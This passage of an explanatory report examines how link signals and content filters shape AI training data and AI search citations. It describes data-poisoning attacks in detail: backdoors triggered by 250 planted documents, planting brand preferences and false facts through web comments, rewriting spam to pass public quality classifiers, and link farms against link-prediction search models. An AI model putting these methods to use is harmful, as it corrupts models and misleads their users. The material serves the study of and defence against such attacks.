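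In June 2026, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, reached the same conclusion about PageRank but found another use for the link graph. They worked with a Common Crawl graph of 13.9 million hosts and 440 million links. Their main measure was betweenness centrality, which scores a host by how often it lies on the shortest path between two others:

B(v) = the sum, over all pairs of hosts s and t, of the share of shortest paths from s to t that pass through v

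Facebook, Google and YouTube had some of the highest scores. A dance-film company's site and a site of personal creative writing scored near the bottom. Badoni and colleagues' method, WebGraphMix, takes half of the training text from the most central hosts and half from the most peripheral. They tested it by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens and evaluating it on 23 tasks.

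| How they chose pages | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 39.8% |
| Highest PageRank (by a closely related measure) | 39.6% |
| Half central, half peripheral | 41.4% |
| Text classifier alone | 42.3% |
| Text classifier combined with the mix | 43.8% |

The 41.4% figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of several mixes tested on the same tasks. With a 412-million-parameter model, the best mix gained only 0.1 points over random selection. The result with the classifier is more convincing, because all 18 reported combinations beat the classifier alone, by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

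Training only on peripheral hosts improved factual knowledge by 1.2 points over random selection, while training only on central hosts reduced it by 0.3 points. A filter that treated links as a measure of trust and kept only well-linked hosts would therefore discard useful text along with the spam.

WebGraphMix would also bring back direct inheritance, since the developer would be reading a link score. Suppose a spammer buys an expired domain that half of the graph's hosts can still reach, and links from it to 1,000 new hosts that have no other incoming links. Every path from those 7 million hosts to the farm now runs through the bought domain:

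7,000,000 × 1,000 = 7 billion pairs

The graph has about 193 trillion pairs, so the domain's share is about 0.00004. Most hosts in the graph score below 0.00001, so the bought domain would count as central. The 1,000 farm hosts lie on almost no shortest paths, so they would count as peripheral. The spammer would therefore have pages eligible for both halves of the mix. In the version with the classifier, the peripheral half favours pages with low centrality and a high score for their text, which would include well-written pages on a link farm.

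### Writing for the filter

The popular FineWeb-Edu filter does not use links to label pages. A large language model rates a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller classifier learns to predict those ratings so that it can score billions of pages with less compute. Developers commonly keep pages that score at least 3.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether style alone could get a page past this filter and two similar ones from Nvidia. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change the presentation but keep the information. Average scores rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. Depending on the filter, 5% to 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined, including science,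 where scores were already high.

The original ratings are partly at fault. Three people rated each of 100 documents by the same criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below the language model's. The researchers picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap for ordinary pages may be smaller.

A spammer should be able to do much better than 7%, because that figure comes from rewriting random pages once without checking the result. All three classifiers are public, so a spammer can score each draft on their own computer, have a language model rewrite any that fail, and publish only those that pass. A link buyer, by contrast, has to pay and may wait months to find out whether the link worked.

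The classifiers can also process only 512 tokens (about 400 words) at a time. If a developer scores only the start of each page, the rest of a long article won't affect its score, whatever it contains.

### What 250 documents can do

Getting through the filter is useful to a spammer only if a few pages can change a model trained on billions. Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by a team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption.

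The planted documents were designed to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. A model that learns from them should write normally until it sees the trigger, and then produce gibberish.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on sets containing 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. They measured the attack's success by how much perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, rose after the trigger. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

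The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text made almost no difference. For the model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. In a second experiment, the researchers taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the number of planted examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data.

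This is good evidence that a large volume of clean data doesn't protect a model from a backdoor. It is much weaker evidence about whether 250 pages could make a model repeat a false claim. Ordinary pages don't use the trigger phrase, so the model learns what should follow it only from the planted documents. In effect, the attacker has created a data void. A false claim about a well-known subject has to compete with all the pages that state the truth, and the model has to repeat it when a user asks an ordinary question. By this reasoning, obscure subjects should be the easiest to lie about, though Souly and colleagues didn't test that.

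The backdoor might also fade with further training. After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive this stage. In the language-switching experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

### Getting the text in

An older attack used expired domains. Some datasets contain only a list of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages or images separately. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could buy domains on the list that had expired and put new content at the old addresses. Everyone who downloaded the dataset afterwards would then receive the attacker's content instead of the content the list's compilers had checked.

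This resembles buying expired domains to improve search rankings, except that the buyer wants the address's place on a list rather than its incoming links. Links therefore matter only if they helped the address get onto the list.

The attack doesn't work on the large text collections that many developers now use. DataComp-LM, for example, distributes text extracted from Common Crawl's archives, and someone who buys an expired domain can't change copies made before the purchase. The purchase can still affect future crawls, because the domain may keep a good rank in Common Crawl's schedule, but the new pages have to pass the same filters as any others.

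According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could edit up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical training collection.

A spammer can also write on other people's pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much text could enter training data through public comment sections in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. To avoid harming real sites, they used stored copies of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and replaced existing comments with their own, which averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the filters for Dolma 3, the training data for the open Olmo 3 models.

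They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. When they extracted the text, 71.9% of the planted comments survived. Rules against junk then let through 28.8% of the pages, the language filter 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% passed all three. Multiplying the stages together gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13% of crawled pages. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 planted documents into the training set.

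An attacker who targeted only pages with comments would need to post far fewer. The 3.4% is the chance that a random page has comments at all. Without that factor, about 4% of comments get through, so around 6,300 would be enough, assuming that the sites accept them and the crawler revisits the pages. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that sites may have protections against bots that don't show up in a stored page.

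The planted comments barely affected whether a page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time. The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a good article helps the comments under it get through. Unlike comment spam aimed at search engines, a planted comment doesn't need a link, because the model trains on the comment's text.

Advertisements failed as a way to plant text in training data. A browser loads an ad's text after the page itself, so the text usually isn't in the copy that a crawler like Common Crawl's stores.

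Some developers also have a language model rewrite pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted claims about the world. The attack Souly and colleagues tested may therefore be easier to stop than ordinary propaganda, which reads like any other text.

### Planting a preference

Graf and colleagues next tested how planted comments affect a model. They wrote short exchanges that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna, and mixed them into the training data of models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They then gave each model new pairs of sentences that differed only in which brand they favoured, and recorded how often it assigned a higher probability to the attacker's version.

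The 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the attacker's brand 52.5% of the time without planted text, 63.7% when planted text made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and 71.5% when it made up 0.1%.

The experiment used fixed shares of planted text, but its results also help address whether the number of planted documents matters more than their share. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the model with 709 million parameters read 11 times as much text as the one with 65 million. This allows comparisons between cases with about the same amount of planted text.

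| Model size | Share planted | Planted tokens | Shift in preference | Shift after instruction training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points | +5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 points | +1.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points | +2.7 points |

Before instruction training, roughly equal amounts of planted text shifted both models' preferences by about the same amount, although the larger model was trained on 11 times as much clean text. This suggests that Souly and colleagues' finding may extend from backdoors to preferences. But Graf and colleagues didn't design their experiment to test this, and their models are tiny by current standards.

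The amounts are also much larger than 250 documents. At about 50 tokens per comment, 284,000 tokens is more than 5,000 comments. If 4% get through the filters, the spammer has to post about 140,000. A program could manage that, though it would be a lot of work for a person. A propaganda operation that publishes in bulk on its own sites, as the pro-Russian Pravda network does, could produce as much text without using comments.

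The last column is more reassuring. After Graf and colleagues gave each model instruction training without planted text, the larger models lost most of the planted preference. At the 0.1% share, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest kept under 15%. The most natural-looking comments, which didn't label the question and answer, left no effect on the largest model.

If this pattern continued, instruction training would nearly erase such preferences from commercial models, which are far larger. But the decline wasn't steady. At all three shares of planted text, the model with 1.3 billion parameters kept more of the shift than the one with 709 million. The experiment also used only one recipe for instruction training, and preferences between these brands were easy to shift because the clean models showed almost none.

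### Planting a false fact

Facts that a model has already learned should be harder to change. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested this by further training eight finished models, with between 0.5 and 48 billion parameters, on text containing false statements about capital cities, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. For comparison, they trained copies of the models on the same text with the true capitals.

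After 1,000 false statements about each country, the models ranked the false capital above the true one in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. After 500, each of the two smallest models still ranked the true capital higher in 15 of 33 cases.

A spammer can't rely on these numbers, because the models were trained on the false statements at the very end, with little true text about the same capitals to offset them. In pretraining, the same statements would be scattered among trillions of tokens, and the developer would train the model further afterwards. The experiment is better evidence of what happens once a model has learned a false statement.

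To study that, Tian and Rizoiu had the models play a guessing game. A board shows eight cities, including a country's true capital and the false one. The model, which can't see the board, answers seven questions such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers.

The models almost always preferred the false capital when tested directly, but their answers led to it in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than for the models trained on true statements. The total damage was greater because the false training also led to other wrong cities. Google's Gemma-2-9B picked the right capital in 88.1% of games after true training and 61.7% after false training, and the false capital accounted for only 10.3 points of the drop. Some of the model's answers fitted the true capital and some the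 false one, and together they could point to a third city.

A model can also pass a direct test but make worse decisions. In the runs with 500 statements, the smallest model lost 63 games to the false capital, all of which its truthfully trained copy had won. In 26 of them, it still preferred the true capital when tested directly. Developers who check for planted facts by asking about them would miss these cases. Correcting the facts with further training restored the direct answers but didn't fully repair the decisions.

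Tian and Rizoiu also tried real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related offences and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a model on 100 passages from such posts, mixed with other text, and asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

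The claim that police had arrested people for arson appeared in 15 of the model's 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. Most of the prompts didn't mention arson, and 13 of the 15 answers containing the claim came from those prompts. When the researchers asked for a public briefing, the claim appeared in 7 of 9 answers.

The planted passages made up 1.76% of this training text, a larger share than any spammer could reach in pretraining. The results also varied between the three training runs, which produced the claim in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers each.

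Models often repeated the claim about arson arrests without the false figure of 183. Tian and Rizoiu then varied the number and the wording separately, and found that posts with the correct figure of 24 still led the model to report arrests if they kept the misleading wording. A filter that checked only for false numbers would have let those posts through.

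## How pages are ranked when an AI system searches the web

A false claim in training data competes with the rest of that data, and later training can weaken it. Neither limit applies to a page that an AI system finds while answering a question, because the model reads the page just before it writes. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found in Google's antitrust case, citing testimony from Microsoft, that AI products treat search results as fact. A planted page therefore mainly has to get onto the short list of results that a search index returns.

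### From a prompt to a ranked list

The model usually starts by rewriting the user's prompt as one or more search queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a researcher asking about new cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8. ChatGPT might send "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" to an outside search provider, look at the results, and send a narrower query such as "CHS-114 conference 2025". Google's AI search features send several related queries at once, which the company calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds leads to searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals".

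The index returns a ranked list for each query. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, said in court that the model then reads the first ten results, gathers the information and writes an answer. Those ten come from a very large collection. Google finds about a trillion web links, and removing duplicates leaves about 100 billion to process for possible indexing.

Links can influence both the ranking and what the index contains. James Allan, Google's expert witness, discussed the possibility that an index could use links from other pages to represent a page its crawler had never downloaded.

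Rewriting the prompt probably helps spammers. A broad question about cancer drugs has thousands of well-linked pages to answer it, but a narrow follow-up query may come close to a data void. Each extra query is also another chance to get in. If a planted page has a 2% chance of appearing in the results for any one query, its chance of appearing at least once in ten independent queries is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

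Queries from the same prompt overlap, so the real gain would be smaller. Google treats pages made mainly to catch these queries as spam.

### Copilot and Bing

Microsoft's Copilot is the clearest example of an AI system indirectly inheriting a search engine's link-authority weaknesses. A Microsoft witness testified that the chatbot writes a query, sends it to Bing and reads the results much as a person would. Another witness said in a deposition that "Copilot relies heavily on how Bing is ranking the results", and that the quality of Bing's index therefore determines the order of Copilot's citations.

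Anything that raises a page's ranking in Bing should therefore make it more likely to appear in Copilot's answers. Van Goethem and colleagues found that bought links have sometimes raised pages in Bing.

Microsoft has changed the system since its witnesses testified. On June 2, 2026, it launched Web IQ, a set of search services for AI systems, as PPC Land (2026) reported. Web IQ still uses Bing's index, according to Search Engine Land. But Jordi Ribas, who runs search and AI at Microsoft, told reporters that ranking matters less for AI agents than for people, because agents keep searching and mainly need the right information from each document. TechWyse's *Microsoft Launches Web IQ* also reports that he said Copilot and ChatGPT used different infrastructure when they launched.

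If an agent reads thirty results where a person would read three, a page gains less from ranking first. It still has to be among the thirty, and Ribas's remarks don't cover how much links help it get there.

### ChatGPT's mixture of sources

Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, testified that quality problems with outside search providers led OpenAI to build its own index. OpenAI had also asked Google for a partnership, which Google declined. OpenAI initially aimed to answer 80% of queries from its own index. Turley said the remaining 20% were much harder because they depend on obscure sources: "we may not know that they even exist."

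OpenAI now says only that ChatGPT "sometimes partners with other search providers" and ranks results by "multiple factors", which it doesn't name. Microsoft says Web IQ powers ChatGPT as well as Copilot.

Between May 21 and July 21, 2026, the data ChatGPT sent to users' browsers labelled search results with the system that had supplied them, according to *ChatGPT built its own search index* (Rudzki, 2026). The label "labrador" meant OpenAI's own index. The other three, "bright", "oxylabs" and "serp", appeared to mean services that automatically copy search results, mostly from Google.

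Resoneo (2026), a French search consultancy, captured 1,249 ChatGPT answers, 760 of them with labels. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows* (2026) reports that on free accounts, OpenAI's index supplied nearly all the results about products, local businesses and questions with settled answers, while news results came about equally from OpenAI's index and Google. On paid accounts in thinking mode, where the model spends longer on a question, about 75% of 16,407 results came from scraping Google and 24% from OpenAI's index.

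In that sample, then, paying users got more results that Google's link-based signals had helped to rank. OpenAI could reorder the scraped results, but a page would still need to rank well on Google to be among them.

Other evidence supports the Google connection. Rudzki's colleague Malte Landwehr chose a website with no search traffic and, on certain days, asked only ChatGPT about it. Google's traffic reports for the site showed a spike on those days. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Using SerpApi To Scrape Google Search Results* (2025), The Information reported in August 2025 that OpenAI was using Google results scraped by the company SerpApi for news and sports. Rudzki's employer and Resoneo both sell services to companies that want to appear in AI answers, but Landwehr's test is simple enough for others to repeat.

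The mix of source labels varies between users. In *ChatGPT Changed How It Picks Sources*, Mohanadasan counted the labels in 30 of his conversations and found 558 results from "bright", 21 from "labrador", 16 from "serp" and none from Bing. In the same week, another user received one of the same pages labelled "bing". Green, in *What can we learn from ChatGPT Search Sources?*, warns that the exact role of these labelled sources is unknown.

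In November 2026, The Verge instead reported that ChatGPT search probably relies heavily on Bing alongside OpenAI's own index, and treated the use of Google as speculation, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The July data are better evidence for the accounts they cover, but the mix may have changed since OpenAI removed the labels. The Chinese report also quotes an OpenAI executive who says ChatGPT now handles 20% as many searches as Google, so the choice of index affects many people.

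It's harder to tell whether OpenAI's own index uses links. Rudzki found traces of how OpenAI's shopping search works. It matches by meaning and with BM25, a standard formula based on how often the query's words appear in a text, then reranks 400 candidates. None of these steps obviously uses links, but OpenAI may rank web pages differently from products.

Metehan Yesilyurt, who built the tool for tracking Common Crawl ranks, published a test site with a billion pages to see how many ChatGPT would collect. By early September 2026, OpenAI's crawler had fetched 6 million and was requesting another 35,000 an hour. It evidently had no limit as tight as the 1,000 addresses Common Crawl allows for unfamiliar domains, though OpenAI may discard most of the pages before anyone searches for them.

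### Perplexity, Meta AI, Claude and Grok

Perplexity executive Dmitry Shevelenko testified in court that the company runs a search, retrieves short extracts from the pages it finds, ranks them and has a language model write the answer. Perplexity built its own index, but Search Engine Roundtable reports that it also uses scraped Google results. Google's link scores could therefore affect its answers even if Perplexity doesn't use them in its own index.

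Google supplies search results directly to Meta. The court found that the two companies have a partnership in which Meta uses a Google search service to ground its models.

When Claude gained web search in March 2025, Anthropic listed Brave Search among the companies that process its users' data. Brave said in a brief filed in the antitrust case that it is the only American company besides Google and Microsoft whose own crawler and index can supply all of its search results. Anthropic may have changed or added providers since, and it has its own search crawler, Claude-SearchBot. Grok, from xAI, searches posts on X as well as the web, but it is unclear whose index supplies its web results.

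More AI companies may come to rely on Google's rankings because of the antitrust case. In September 2025, the court ruled that Google must offer qualified competitors its ranked web results for five years, on ordinary commercial terms. A competitor can use them for up to 40% of its queries in the first year, after which the limit falls. The court based the 40% limit on a study of Bing in which 38.7% of desktop searches were for queries made fewer than 100 times in a year.

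The court expected competitors to use Google mainly for rare queries, which OpenAI finds hardest to answer from its own index. For those queries, where planted pages face the least competition, their AI systems would get Google's defences and any remaining weaknesses in its link signals. The court didn't make Google share its page-quality scores, partly because they come mostly from sources other than user data, such as PageRank. A competitor could therefore use Google rankings that links had influenced, but would have to compute link scores for its own index.

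### FastSearch and RankEmbed

Google grounds Gemini with FastSearch, which produces a short ranked list of web results. FastSearch is faster than ordinary Google Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are lower in quality than Search's fully ranked ones. This description comes from the court, which relied on testimony from Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search.

Other companies can use FastSearch only through Vertex AI, part of Google's cloud service. They receive information from the results but not the ranked list, so they can't easily check which pages FastSearch ranks highest. The Gemini app also uses Vertex AI, but it has access to parts of Google's Knowledge Graph as well, a database of facts about people, places and things.

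FastSearch depends mainly on RankEmbed, a model with two encoders. One encoder turns the query into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each page. RankEmbed then compares them by their dot product, multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results:

score = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

Here q is the query's vector, d is the page's vector and n is the number of positions in each.

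A toy example with three-number vectors shows how this differs from matching words. Suppose the query "how do I stop my tap dripping" has the vector (0.9, 0.1, 0.3). A page about replacing a worn faucet washer has (0.8, 0.2, 0.4), and a page about tap dancing has (0.1, 0.9, 0.2).

Faucet page: 0.72 + 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.86

Dancing page: 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.24

The faucet page ranks higher even though only the dancing page contains the word "tap". Training sets the numbers so that queries score highly with relevant pages. The method is fast because the search engine can compute the page vectors in advance and only has to encode the query when someone searches.

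According to the court, Google trained RankEmbed on scores that human raters gave to search results and on a share of 70 days of search logs, which record queries, results and clicks. The notes of the call with Google's Pandu Nayak, a U.S. Department of Justice exhibit, mention a single month rather than 70 days, so the two accounts may describe different versions of the model.

Nayak's statements about rare queries also seem to conflict. At trial, he said RankEmbedBERT, a later version of RankEmbed, "particularly helped with long-tail queries". According to the notes of the call, RankEmbed performs well on common queries but "can perform poorly for tail queries".

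In full Search, RankEmbed works alongside many other signals and can improve results for rare queries by finding pages that word matching would miss. On its own, it might still do worse on rare queries than on common ones, because its training data included few examples like them. This would affect FastSearch more than full Search, since FastSearch relies mainly on RankEmbed. If so, Gemini's grounding is probably weakest for the narrow queries that spammers find easiest to target.

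### Whether links still count

Many search marketers concluded from the court's description that links no longer matter for Google's AI answers. Search Engine Journal's *Google Antitrust Case* is subtitled "AI Overviews Use FastSearch, Not Links". AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries above Google's ordinary results. Search Engine Land's *Google FastSearch* states that RankEmbed focuses on meaning "rather than traditional authority metrics such as backlinks".

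The argument has some force, because pointing a thousand new links at a page doesn't change its text, and a model that takes only text as input would give the page the same vector as before. But the court never found that RankEmbed uses only text. According to the notes of Nayak's call, its embedding reflects the meaning of queries and documents "in addition to other signals", which the notes don't name. If one of those signals were a link-based quality score, a link farm could change the page's vector directly.

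Links could also have influenced the model through its training data. Suppose ten pages answer a query equally well, and Google shows the five with the best links first. Users mostly click on those five, and the logs record them as good answers. A model trained on the logs would learn to favour whatever those pages have in common, such as their style or, if its input includes them, the names of their sites. Human raters may correct some of this, but they also scored Google's search results.

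As with GPT-3's filter, a spammer could exploit this by copying the style or publishing on a favoured site. A new link farm would help only after Google retrained the model, and only if the farm had got its target into results that people clicked on.

FastSearch also has to choose from the pages that Google has crawled and kept, and links have at least a small influence on that selection. The record doesn't show whether links influence Gemini's grounding more strongly.

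The marketers' conclusion is even weaker for AI Overviews. The court's finding is about grounding "Gemini models", and the opinion says elsewhere that AI Overviews use a branch of the Gemini family. But the opinion also says that Google doesn't use FastSearch results for its search results page, where AI Overviews appear, although that sentence may refer only to the ordinary list of links. Haynes, a search consultant who helped publicise the FastSearch passage, wrote that we don't know whether FastSearch or the regular ranking chooses the links in AI Overviews.

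Google's AI search features appear to rely on its regular search ranking. A guide for website owners that Google published on May 15, 2026, says that AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search feature, are "rooted in our core Search ranking and quality systems". A page must be in Google's index and eligible to appear in ordinary search before either feature can show it. Google kept this wording in the version online in December 2026. An earlier Google paper, *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search*, says that Google integrated its "core web ranking systems" into AI Overviews, which it built to present information that top web results support.

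PageRank is an input to Google's quality score. If Google's description is accurate, AI Overviews and AI Mode inherit some of the influence of links, much as Copilot does from Bing.

The guide isn't sworn testimony, and it doesn't mention how links affect the ranking. "Core Search ranking" could also include RankEmbed, one of Google's top-level signals. Google may even use FastSearch for Web Guide, a search experiment that groups results by theme. Resoneo cites a report by Pete Meyers of the search software company Moz that FastSearch supplies Web Guide's results. Still, the guide directly addresses AI Overviews and the FastSearch finding doesn't, so links more likely than not still help decide which pages AI Overviews use.

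### Search engines that learn to predict links

Exa is a search company that launched as Metaphor in 2022 and now sells search to AI developers. It deliberately trained its original model on links, whereas RankEmbed may have learned about them by accident.

Web authors usually describe a page before they link to it. For example, a blogger might write "the best introduction to beekeeping I've found is here", followed by a link. In training, the text is the model's input and the linked page is the correct answer. After training on enough examples, the model can predict which page someone would link to after a new piece of text. Users of the early version got the best results by writing queries as if they were about to share a link.

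Past links have already shaped the model's weights and predictions, so the search engine doesn't need to count links when a query arrives.

A simplified calculation shows how a link farm might affect such a model. Suppose the training data contain 100 links that follow phrases like "a good beginner's guide to beekeeping", and 60 of them lead to the same honest page. A model that fitted the data perfectly would give that page a probability of 60%. A spammer then adds 300 links to a different page, each after the same sort of phrase. The probabilities become

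Spam page: 300/400 = 75%

Honest page: 60/400 = 15%

For an obscure subject with only four genuine links, the spammer would need just twelve to reach 75%.

TrustRank would give no weight to 300 links from new pages that have no incoming links themselves. The model in this example counts every link equally, so the link farm is much more effective against it. A developer could prevent this by removing spam before training or by giving more weight to links from trusted sites. Real models also don't fit their data perfectly, and Exa has built newer systems since its first. It would take an experiment to find out how many links a farm would need against Exa.

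The spammer has to plant these links before the developer collects the training data, and removing them afterwards doesn't undo their effect until the developer retrains the model. A model like this can also score a page that has no links, by comparing its text with the kinds of pages people have linked to. A spammer who missed the training run could still try to get a high score by writing a page that resembles a popular beekeeping guide.

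## Whether the pages that AI search cites are well linked

It's often unclear whether the index behind an AI search service uses links, but anyone can see which pages its answers cite. If links helped those pages get chosen, they should be better linked than other pages on the same subject. Few of the many audits of cited pages published since 2025 measured links. Most measured how popular the cited sites are or how often Google returns the same sites, which are poor substitutes for measuring links.

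### How popular the cited sites are

In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) sent 4,706 queries to Google and five AI search systems in September 2025. The queries included old Bing searches, questions people had asked ChatGPT, product comparisons and trending topics. The researchers then looked up each site in Tranco, a list of the million most popular domains.

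The list included 89% of the sites in Google's ordinary results. The figures for the AI systems were 86% for GPT-4o Search, 85% for AI Overviews, 84% for Perplexity's Sonar, 83% for Gemini and 81% for a version of GPT-4o that could decide whether to search.

These gaps are small compared with how strongly all six systems favour popular sites. Metehan Yesilyurt's rank tracker covers about 18 million domains, and a random pick from them would be a top-million site about 6% of the time. Popular sites also have more pages, so this preference doesn't show that links are responsible.

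Among sites in the top million, Google's median site ranked 2,352nd. Sonar's was less popular, at 5,647th. The median site for GPT-4o with optional search was more popular than Google's, at 1,124th, though that system often cited nothing.

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is a larger audit that compared six AI services with Google and Bing. It used 55,936 queries, mostly about topics that were trending in the United States in July and August 2025.

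| Service | Median Tranco rank of cited sites (lower is more popular) |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 713 |
| Google Search | 746 |
| Perplexity | 1,362 |
| Google AI Mode | 1,809 |
| Bing | 2,412 |
| Grok | 2,507 |
| Gemini | 3,805 |
| Copilot | 3,912 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI services other than ChatGPT tend to cite less popular sites than traditional search engines do. These medians support that conclusion in comparison with Google, but the sites that Perplexity and AI Mode cited were more popular than those Bing returned.

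Copilot's result shows that the popularity of cited sites is a poor guide to whether links matter. Microsoft's witnesses testified that Copilot reads Bing's results and depends heavily on their order, yet the median site Copilot cited was considerably less popular than Bing's. An AI service can evidently rely on a search engine's ranking, including whatever links contribute to it, and still cite less popular sites than the engine shows its users.

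*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared three Google products using 11,500 queries on December 7 and 8, 2025. All three returned sources for 7,439 of the queries.

| | Google Search | AI Overviews | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All sources: share from the 1,000 most popular sites | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |
| First source only: share from the 1,000 most popular sites | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |

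The researchers also ran regressions to separate popularity from other characteristics of a site. For each query, they listed every source that AI Overviews, Gemini or Google Search returned, and estimated how each characteristic changed the chance that each AI product would cite a source, compared with the chance that Google Search would return it. Both AI products were significantly less likely than Google Search to use popular sites, and the difference was largest for sites ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th. They were also less likely to use government and educational sites, but no more likely to use sites with known security threats.

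Grossman and colleagues point out that these results only compare the products with one another. Their data contain no pages that all three left out, so the regressions wouldn't detect it if links helped a page get into all three.

Gemini cites less popular sites partly because some popular sites block it, which is separate from how it ranks pages. It never cited 21 well-known publishers, including the New York Times, the BBC, Reuters and Nature, although Google Search and AI Overviews each returned them for at least 20 queries. All 21 block Google-Extended in robots.txt, which is how sites opt out of having their pages used to train or ground Gemini. Popular sites still did worse in the regressions, which accounted for this blocking.

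### Why a low rank doesn't rule out links

Tranco combines several lists of popular sites. Most of these lists estimate traffic, and only Majestic's counts links, so a Tranco rank isn't a link score. A video-streaming site may have millions of visitors but hardly any good links, and the reverse may be true of a university department's site that academics around the world link to.

Even if an audit used a true link score, a low average for cited pages would not show that the service ignores links. Suppose someone asks about running shoes, and the service searches for "wide trail shoes for flat feet". The only good matches might be two specialist blogs, ranked 200,000th and 900,000th by links. If the service picks the first because it has better links, links have decided the outcome, but the audit would just record another obscure source.

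Reading further down the results has a similar effect. In the data from Grossman and colleagues, 52.7% of Google's top-ranked results came from the top 1,000 sites, compared with 37.8% of all first-page results. A service that used Google's ranking unchanged but read more of it would therefore cite less popular sites than a person who clicks on the first result would visit.

Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish sites that only AI services cited from sites that only Google or Bing returned. Its two most influential inputs were Tranco rank and the number of outgoing links, and the researchers conclude that AI services favour sites with more links out to reputable sources. This finding is easy to misread, because outgoing links don't measure whether other sites trust the page.

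### Overlap with Google's results

AI services clearly don't just summarise Google's first page. If they did, they would inherit its link signals almost completely. Grossman and colleagues measured overlap as the number of pages that two products both returned, divided by the number that either returned. It averaged 0.18 between AI Overviews and Google Search, 0.16 between Gemini and Google Search, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. Each product returned about nine sources per query, so an overlap of 0.18 means they shared roughly three.

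Chance variation can't account for this, because when the researchers ran the same queries twice at the same time, the two AI Overviews runs had an overlap of 0.66 and the two Google Search runs had an overlap of 0.78.

Other audits also found low overlap, but the amount depends on how many results they check and whether they count domains or pages. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the domains in AI Overviews weren't in Google's top 10 results for the same query, but only 27% were missing from the top 100. For individual pages, more than 40% were missing from the top 100. AI Overviews often cited a different page on a site that Google also ranked.

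Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Navigating the Shift*, asked AI search tools 1,000 questions such as "Rank the best airlines from 1 to 10". The overlap between the domains each tool cited and those in Google's top 10 was 15.2% for Perplexity, 12.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 11.1% for Gemini and 4.0% for GPT-4o. For more than half the questions, GPT-4o cited no domain from Google's top 10.

The same study found that AI services tend to cite newer pages. On questions about cars, the median age of the pages they cited was between 148 and 217 days, compared with 493 days for Google's results. New pages have had less time to attract links, so favoring them would lower the number of links to cited pages even if the service also rewarded links.

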